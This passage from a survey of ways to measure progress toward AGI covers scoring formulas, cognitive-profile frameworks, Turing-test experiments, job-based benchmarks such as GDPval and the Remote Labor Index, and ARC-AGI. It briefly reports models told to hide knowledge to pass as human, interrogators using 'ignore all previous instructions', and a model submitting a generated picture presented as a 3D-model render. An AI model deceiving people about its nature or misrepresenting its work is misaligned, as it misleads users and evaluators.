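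Scores near zero also have an exaggerated effect on the strict averages. Fourati considers a hypothetical model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. Progress in memory may well be more valuable than further progress in mathematics, but the size of the second increase comes mostly from the formula for the geometric mean.

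Fourati argues that the stricter score is more realistic because it is closer to results on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5's 24% is fairly near the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is near its 6% on a different benchmark. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average across ten abilities measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The comparison also uses only two models and a different benchmark for each.

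A stricter average also creates a new problem, because the score then depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning. Fourati shows that a geometric mean of the parts, using the original weights, would lower that to 19%, because GPT-5 scored zero on one part, adaptation. Most people would also score zero on something if their abilities were divided finely enough. If musical ability were listed separately, a brilliant engineer who cannot hold a tune would score zero on it, and a strict average would rate her as having almost no intelligence.

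Fourati accepts that no single number can fully describe general intelligence, and wants developers to publish the ordinary average alongside the stricter one. A large difference between the two averages is a useful warning that a profile is uneven, though the profile itself also shows where the weaknesses are.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), has no overall score. It criticises earlier efforts, including the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The second criticism affects how to interpret GPT-5's score of 57% on that battery. The battery requires competition algebra, university-level probability and, for full marks on the grids of shapes, a rank in the top tenth of people. Hendrycks and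 colleagues say that 100% represents somebody highly proficient at everything tested, not just anyone with a degree. Many graduates would fall short of 100%, so GPT-5's score does not mean that it had 57% of a typical graduate's ability.

The new framework lists eight basic abilities:

- perception, which is taking in information from the environment
- generation, which includes producing text, speech and actions
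- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, which include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others at once.

The differences between the two lists show how much the choice and weighting of abilities depend on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues want testers to report it separately, because it depends partly on the hardware and the network. Only Hendrycks and colleagues list mathematics as a separate ability, and only Burnell and colleagues list metacognition. Hendrycks and colleagues place social skills under several other headings. Reading faces, for example, comes under visual processing.

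Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three stages:

1. Testers give it a wide range of tasks for each ability. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Some should be easy for people, because AI may still find those hard.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population who have at least finished secondary school.
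3. The testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats in each ability. The ten percentages form its profile.

On this view, a system that falls below the median in any ability has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

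Few people would be above the median in all ten abilities. If every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5, which is close to the usual figure for mental tests in people, and the scores followed bell curves, about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten, and the other ten people would each have at least one "significant weakness". If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them (½ to the power of ten).

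Burnell and colleagues write that a system lagging behind people in even one ability clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, most people would fail to meet that standard too. The rule is far more convincing for a gap like GPT-5's in memory, where it remembers nothing, unlike nearly every adult. Percentiles alone can't distinguish a small gap from a (near-)total one, because a system that does slightly worse than the weakest person in the sample and one that fails completely would both beat 0% of people. Testers should therefore publish the underlying scores as well.

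Testers who leave out a total score still have to combine results, because each ability, such as memory or reasoning, covers many tasks and the system gets a single position for it. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and statistical models that account for each question's difficulty as ways to do this. They also want testers to report the uncertainty of every result, since an AI system can give a different answer each time it attempts the same task.

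The framework still lacks many of the tests it needs, and the profiles in the paper are of three imaginary systems. The largest gaps are in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to fill these gaps on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes. Entries closed in April, and Google DeepMind planned to announce the winners on 1 June. One entrant built a benchmark for executive functions (Lothian, 2026, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*). Even with new tests, researchers would still have to check that each test measures the right ability, then give them all to a representative sample of people, to get a real profile.

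### Does a saved note count as memory?

The two groups disagree about how to treat a system's tools, which affects how they would score its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether the machine has the underlying ability, so they switch external tools off. Burnell and colleagues want to know how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses, so they would test the whole system, including any tools its developer has built in. An assistant with good built-in notes might therefore do well on memory in a Google DeepMind profile but get no credit for this in the earlier battery.

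Testing the whole system reflects what customers use, and developers often don't disclose enough for outsiders to separate the model from the software around it. But Burnell and colleagues admit that this makes intelligence depend on that software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up the date of a battle, the result shows how well it searches, not what it knows about history. At the very least, they say, people in the comparison group should have the same tools.

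### Rating tasks by what they demand

A percentile always depends on the people in the sample. The ADeLe project, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, instead uses written scales to rate how much of various abilities and kinds of knowledge each task requires. A question about a train timetable might require very little specialist knowledge but a fair amount of reasoning, while a question about a rare disease might be the reverse.

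Researchers then look at how a model's success rate falls as a demand rises. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks at level 2 for reasoning, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, when the tasks demand little else. Its reasoning ability is about level 3, where it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon uses the same idea, but measures difficulty by how long people take to do a task. Using several scales can also help explain a failure. If the model fails a question that demands level 2 reasoning and level 5 medical knowledge, the likely cause is a lack of medical knowledge.

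The ratings can also help predict how a model will do on a task it has not yet been given, which a single total like 57% cannot do. However, people have to choose and write the scales, and a language model applies them to the questions, so mistakes in either step affect every result. To tell from the levels whether a machine matches a well-educated adult, researchers would also need to know what levels such adults reach.

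### Do tests made for people suit machines?

Intelligence tests are meant to show differences between people, so psychologists drop any question that every adult answers correctly. Factor analysis also depends on differences between people, so a theory built on it may omit abilities that every healthy adult has but a machine might lack.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including many tasks that are easy for people, such as judging whether a scene in a video is physically possible. Burnell and colleagues go further by also drawing on brain imaging, laboratory experiments and studies of patients. Studies of patients are especially useful because an injury can reveal an ability that everyone else takes for granted.

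A test may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. People's scores on the grids of shapes predict how well they do on many other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not be true of AI, so they give reasoning no more weight than any other ability. This stops the battery from relying too heavily on one kind of puzzle, but it doesn't show that a machine solves the puzzles by reasoning. A model trained on thousands of published examples might have learned the usual patterns. To reduce that risk, the testers use two private sets of grids. For other tests they recommend rewording the questions, or using similar new ones, to see whether the score falls.

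Some items have more ordinary weaknesses. They are all in English, and the culture questions are mostly about the United States. One working-memory example depends on the plot of the film *Wicked*. Several pass marks refer to public benchmarks, which may have been in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards English and one culture. In response to the wider criticism, they say that their definition consists of tasks, not a fixed set of questions. They add that passing a benchmark is usually necessary but not enough, and that testers can replace it when a better one appears.

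This flexibility should help the battery stay useful longer than an ordinary benchmark, but it makes the score less definite. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that different testers could give the same model different totals, and they leave readers to decide whether a tester's judgement was reasonable. Aguilera Briones rated this kind of definition "high" for having an agreed test. That rating seems generous if two competent testers can disagree about whether a model close to the pass mark has passed.

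The broadest objection is that human abilities are the wrong list for a machine. Burnell and colleagues agree that some aspects of human thought may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers. They offer their list as a starting point that researchers should revise. A human list is still appropriate for checking the claim that a machine matches people, but it is a poor guide to how useful or dangerous the machine is. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and point out that an AI able to design a pandemic virus or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI.

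A profile also doesn't show how well a machine would do a particular job. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated interactions between people. They say that researchers still need to test these connections, and that anyone deploying a system should first try it on the actual work.

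## Can a conversation, a practical task or a job be the test?

Batteries of mental tests measure abilities one at a time. Another approach is to give the machine a complete task, such as holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or finishing a project for a paying client. Testers then don't need a list of abilities to measure, but a machine may succeed at the task without the general ability that a person would need.

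### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. The machine does well if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. Typing hides the machine's appearance and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, and leaves the interrogator free to ask about almost anything. His sample questions included a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum.

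Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Some people later treated this forecast as the pass mark, though Turing didn't set one or say who the interrogators should be. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at one event that it was human, but many AI researchers rejected the claim that it had passed.

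The best evidence comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

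Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with each of two prompts. In the short one, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The longer one added the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves off full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. GPT-4o received only the short prompt. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a poor imitation. All the systems delayed their replies, as if typing.

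| System | Chosen as human by students | By Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human nearly three times as often as they picked the real person it was compared with. If they had guessed at random, they would have picked the machine half the time.

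Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its score is not significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games against Prolific participants, which was not significantly below half, but 42% of 400 games would have been. The 73% result doesn't have this weakness, because it was significantly above half in both groups. Even the versions without a persona met Turing's forecast, since interrogators identified the human in only 62 to 64% of those games.

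### Why the pass settled little

Few interrogators tested what Turing would have called thinking. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought no AI would be so rude.

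The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, without changing what the model knew or could work out. Jones and Bergen reply that style can't be the whole explanation, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. That is true, but in eight messages between strangers, an interrogator has little besides style to judge by. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether the credit goes to the model or to whoever wrote the prompt, since adapting to instructions is part of what makes these models flexible. Playing a character well is an ability, but only one of many.

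Imitating a person can also require a machine to hide what it can do, because a machine that answered every question as well as it could would be identified. Turing anticipated this in his sample conversation, where the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105,621, which is wrong by 100. GPT-4.5's persona included an instruction not to show wide knowledge of the world. This was sensible, because the interrogators who judged a partner to be human for not knowing something were among the most accurate.

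Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly tests how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is only part of this. Their result still matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of short conversations, where it is enough that the other person doesn't notice a difference.

### A longer and harder conversation

A test lasting several hours would be much more informative. The interrogator could teach both partners an invented game, talk about something else, and then ask them to play it. Contradictions would have time to appear, and a machine could not rely on five-word answers for that long.

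Better interrogators might help too. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most accurate interrogators said something bizarre to see how their partners would react, or told them to ignore all previous instructions, but few people tried this. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology and paying interrogators for correct verdicts. Their data give limited support for recruiting experts, because people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting them. Shared background may have been more useful, since the students, who could ask about campus slang and places to have lunch, did better than the Prolific participants.

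Even when the questions are harder, a machine has to hide abilities that people lack. If an expert asked for the product of two 12-digit numbers, the machine would have to pretend that it couldn't work this out at once. Passing a long, adversarial test would be good evidence of a wide range of human abilities, but a machine could fail merely because it imitated human limits badly.

### Originality, coffee and a degree

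Other proposals drop the deception and set a single task that seems to need general intelligence.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001 as a test of originality. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything. A machine passes if it produces something its designers cannot explain from its design, using a process it can repeat, which rules out lucky faults. The designers of a modern neural network know how they trained it but usually can't trace why it produced a particular result. AlphaGo, for example, played moves that surprised experts, though it could only play Go. Hardly any machine passes if a general account of the training counts as an explanation, but many narrow ones pass if the designers have to explain each step.

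Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine enters an ordinary American home and makes a cup of coffee. It would have to find the coffee, a mug and the coffee maker, then work out which buttons to press. This tests perception, movement and common sense in an unfamiliar place. In 2024 a humanoid robot from the company Figure learned from videos how to operate a pod coffee machine, and in 2025 researchers in Edinburgh demonstrated a robotic arm that made coffee while the kitchen around it changed. Neither had to search an unfamiliar home. A developer could also train a robot on thousands of kitchens until it passed the test, and that robot might still be unable to use a sewing machine.

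In Goertzel's robot student test, a robot would have to enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. A person who did this would have spent years learning unfamiliar material in several subjects. A language model has already been trained on most of the undergraduate curriculum, so it could pass the exams without learning anything in class. A fairer test would use courses on material that the model had never processed.

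Whether the test is a conversation, a practical task or a job, the developer knows the task beforehand and can prepare the machine for it. Testers can make this preparation harder by using many different tasks.

### Ten tasks or four conditions

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

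1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately without spoilers.
2. Answer questions about a new novel, including things that it only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
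6. Write more than 10,000 lines of reliable, bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

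According to the AGI Society, they regard success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The society adds that Marcus referred to these criteria when he answered Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

AI has probably come closest on the tenth task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours. The task covers any proof in the literature and this is only one, but it is famously long and difficult. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are relevant to the fourth task, though commercial video games are much richer. Whether an AI passes the three prize tasks depends heavily on who judges them.

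The pass mark is eight out of ten, so a system must succeed at one or more of the three prize tasks to pass. Hardly anyone could do eight of the tasks. Passing would therefore be evidence of abilities well beyond an ordinary person's, and a system that failed might still be as capable as that person.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs exact conditions because its users predict when the first "general AI system" will be announced. A single system has to meet all four:

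- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try hard to expose it.
- With a suitable robot body and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car.
- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it averages at least 90% and scores at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt.

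Leading models passed the 90% average on MMLU some time ago. But a model that knew all the right answers could still fail the requirement that applies to each subject, because some of the questions contain errors. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions. Current models can probably meet the programming condition, although developers now seldom report results on such an old benchmark.

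Established results are further from meeting the other two conditions. Jones and Bergen's experiment would not count, because it used short text chats and untrained interrogators. Robots at MIT assembled a simple IKEA table in 2013, working out the order of steps from the shapes of the parts, but they had been built for that kind of job. Metaculus requires one integrated system, so a developer could not pair such a robot with a separate chatbot and claim both results.

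The same rule should apply to any list of achievements. As the AGI Society points out, OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal model, not Astra, so it can't count as one of Astra's achievements.

### From Nilsson's employment test to GDPval

Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. It counts the jobs that machines can do, so a machine gets no credit for seeming human and doesn't need to hide its strengths. Because jobs in an economy vary so much, the test also covers a broad range of abilities without anyone having to invent a list of tasks.

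Nilsson saw a weakness in this test, because a thousand machines, each built for one job, would score as well as a single machine that could do all of those jobs. He therefore urged researchers to build a general system that people could teach, much as an employer trains a new worker.

Testing a machine on a whole job is hard because the job may last years and involve hundreds of colleagues, so recent benchmarks use samples of work.

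Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, a benchmark for OpenAI based on work in the American economy. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of gross domestic product and chose 44 occupations within them. These were the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer, meaning that computer work made up at least 60% of their tasks after weighting for importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 altogether, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quotation for medical equipment from a spreadsheet of prices and check it against international standards.

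For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the AI and the human expert, and judged one better or the two equally good. Each comparison took over an hour. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Grok's work sometimes included its name and OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, so a single verdict is rather uncertain, but each model received about nine verdicts per task.

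The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In February 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) listed GPT-5.2 Pro as the top scorer, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Several stronger models have appeared since.

These percentages do not translate directly into time saved. On average, the experts needed 404 minutes per task and GPT-5 needed about four and a half, which makes it 90 times faster. But an expert also spent 109 minutes checking the result. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, and if the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks from scratch, the average time is:

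4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The saving is therefore about 11%. For GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, the same calculation gives more than 460 minutes, so using it would take the expert longer than working alone. A model as fast as GPT-5 saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%.

This calculation is probably too harsh, because work that loses a comparison may still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", the rating for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. That 3% corresponds to about one in every 55 of all GPT-5's tasks. An employee who made such mistakes that often would soon lose the job, however good the rest of their work was.

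### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from work that clients had already bought. They paid freelancers on the website Upwork for samples of past projects, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240. Each one includes the brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. In one project, the freelancer had to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5, and the median price was $200. All but ten are private, so developers can't train on them.

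Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether the AI's is at least as good and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. About 18% of the AI submissions contained corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. For example, one system delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes.

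Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher rate doesn't show that these evaluators were more reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative now that many more projects pass.

The automation rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Claude Fable 5 a rate of 15.8% in July 2026. An earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and Astra with 20.8%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het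 thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Only one project separates second and third place, but Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects is too large to be luck.

Part of the increase comes from better test conditions. In the original tests, systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend $150 per project and the other models $50, though $150 is still less than the median price of the human work. Better conditions can't explain the whole increase, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

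The Center for AI Safety says the rate has been doubling every three months. One more doubling would take it to about 83%, after which it could not double again because it cannot exceed 100%.

AI grading would save developers a great deal of money, but its scores are not comparable with those from human graders, even on the same tasks. The Center for AI Safety found that its automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to be produced from a 3D model but came from an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice that it was crude.

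### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In autumn 2025, people could have cited GDPval to argue that AI had almost caught up with professionals, or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it could do almost none of their work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tasks written by professionals | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
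| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Grader's decision | Which version is better, or a tie | Whether a client would accept the AI's version as equal |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best first result | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later top score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

Projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. Length seems to matter in GDPval, where models did worse on tasks that took people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by human working time, the models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly with length. METR's time horizon assumes that success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the Center concluded that this method doesn't suit such varied work. For example, a skilled person can transcribe some music quickly, while an AI may fail at it.

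A large project can be hard simply because it has many parts. If a client wants ten files and a system has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). A typical GDPval task requires only one file.

The context supplied explains less of the gap than one might expect. Brand and Burnham point out that both benchmarks give the AI everything it needs and nothing irrelevant, whereas an office worker has to find the right material among many files and applications. GDPval's instructions can be especially helpful because they often specify where to find the data and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length by removing such guidance, GPT-5 did worse. AI may likewise do worse when freelance briefs leave more for the worker to decide.

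A stricter standard of acceptance does not seem to explain the gap between the two benchmarks. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its GDPval comparisons, and experts rated about 29% of a sample of those losses as unfit for use. This suggests that at least 80% of its work was good enough to use, even though much of it was worse than the expert's. If GDPval's graders had asked only whether a client could accept the work, the gap would have been even wider.

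The most important difference is probably the kind of work. The evaluators had to be able to judge the freelance projects by looking or listening, so the selection leans towards design, animation and sound. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. In 2025, AI systems were much better at producing text than at detecting that a house had changed shape between two drawings. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* likewise attributes the conflicting results to the content and context of the tasks.

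### Is economic value evidence of generality?

High earnings alone are poor evidence of generality. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to turn this into $1 million. A general intelligence might do this by starting a company, but a program that can only trade, or one that was lucky, might also reach the target. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year. The model compared 22 ideas, chose a news service for people who sell equipment to local governments, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The range of things it did to set up the service is better evidence of breadth than any income from it would be.

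Prices are also a bad measure of how much ability a task requires. They depend partly on how many people can do the work, so a job that nearly everyone can do may pay little even if no machine can do it. Prices also change once machines take over the work. If an AI can make a $200 logo for $1, the price of logos will soon fall, and the AI would then score lower on a test based on current prices because it had succeeded. The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem of changing prices by keeping the original ones.

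The better argument for tests of paid work is that they cover many unrelated tasks. Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they moved to next. They argue that a system able to do all current remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have general skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared. Nilsson's test should likewise require one system to do the different jobs, without having trained on the test. The private projects meet the second condition reasonably well, although a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar projects.

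The argument is about a system that can do *all* remote work, and neither benchmark covers that. Both leave out work that involves talking to clients or colleagues, and GDPval also omits tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even systems with near-perfect scores would mostly change how people do their jobs, with more time spent planning, delegating and checking. Mollick observes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

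Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, where people already knew what they expected of an employee. None of the six met that standard, although two were at the top of Epoch's own index of general capability.

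## Can the speed of learning something new be the test?

Tests of paid work show what a system can do now, but not how much preparation it needed. A person who has mastered one job can usually learn another, while a program trained at great expense for one job may have to be retrained from scratch for the next. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that intelligence is this capacity to learn, and that researchers should measure it directly. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to try to do this.

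### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill at any known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. If an engineer solves an IQ question and writes the solution into a program, the program's correct answer reflects the engineer's intelligence rather than its own. With enough data, a program could play a video game very well by storing a good move for millions of situations and looking up the nearest match, without being able to handle anything new.

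His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into new skill. In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to a system's score:

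skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- **Skill** is the level the system reaches, weighted by how much people value that level at the task.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that the system cannot get from its initial knowledge or from what worked in training.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system has at the start.
- **Experience** is the new, relevant information it receives during training. Repetition counts only if the system is still learning from it.

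The full formula averages the result over many tasks and over the different courses of training that a system might receive.

Suppose two systems both score 80% on a test. The other figures are also invented.

| | Quick | Drilled |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Result | 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.09 |

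An ordinary benchmark would rank Drilled and Quick equal. Drilled received less than three times as much relevant information as Quick, but its result is about 13 times lower, because the extra training both increases the denominator and leaves less for Drilled to work out by itself.

As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate the exact result for a real system. Chollet accepts that the result also depends on which tasks people include and how they value them. Like LeCun, he thinks human intelligence is specialised, and concludes that a test of human-like intelligence should use tasks that matter to people.

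One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. The definition does not easily account for someone who learns slowly but ends up with a deeper understanding than anyone else. Chollet presents it as a useful definition, not as the only correct one.

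### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, gives about three worked examples, each with a coloured input grid and a coloured output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input and must produce the exact output, including its size. The puzzles don't involve language and are meant to need only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that objects hold together.

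In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. A solver might proceed as follows (the distances are invented):

1. In the first example, the red shape moves three squares to the right. "Move three squares right" fits.
2. In the second, it moves five squares down, so that rule is wrong. "Move until it touches blue" fits both.
3. The third example fits the new rule too.
4. In the test grid, the blue shape is on the left, so the solver moves the red shape left until they touch and fills in every cell of the answer.

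Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the solution to one should not help with another.

The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, a system that kept training while it took the test had raised the best score to 53.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, reports that ordinary language models did poorly and that commercial models began to make substantial progress with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering.

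ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. That year's winning competition entry scored 24% using a fairly small model trained partly on artificial puzzles. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize in 2024 or 2025.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 and offered $2 million in prizes across two competitions (ARC Prize, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

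To score a level, testers divide the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the system needed, then square the result. Thinking does not count as an action. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Testers stop a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the person.

Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. If a system matches people on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score is:

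(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 47%

### How ARC Prize set the human baseline

ARC Prize tested almost 500 members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all. According to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. A game that only one person in five could finish would still have a 62% chance of passing the two-in-ten rule.

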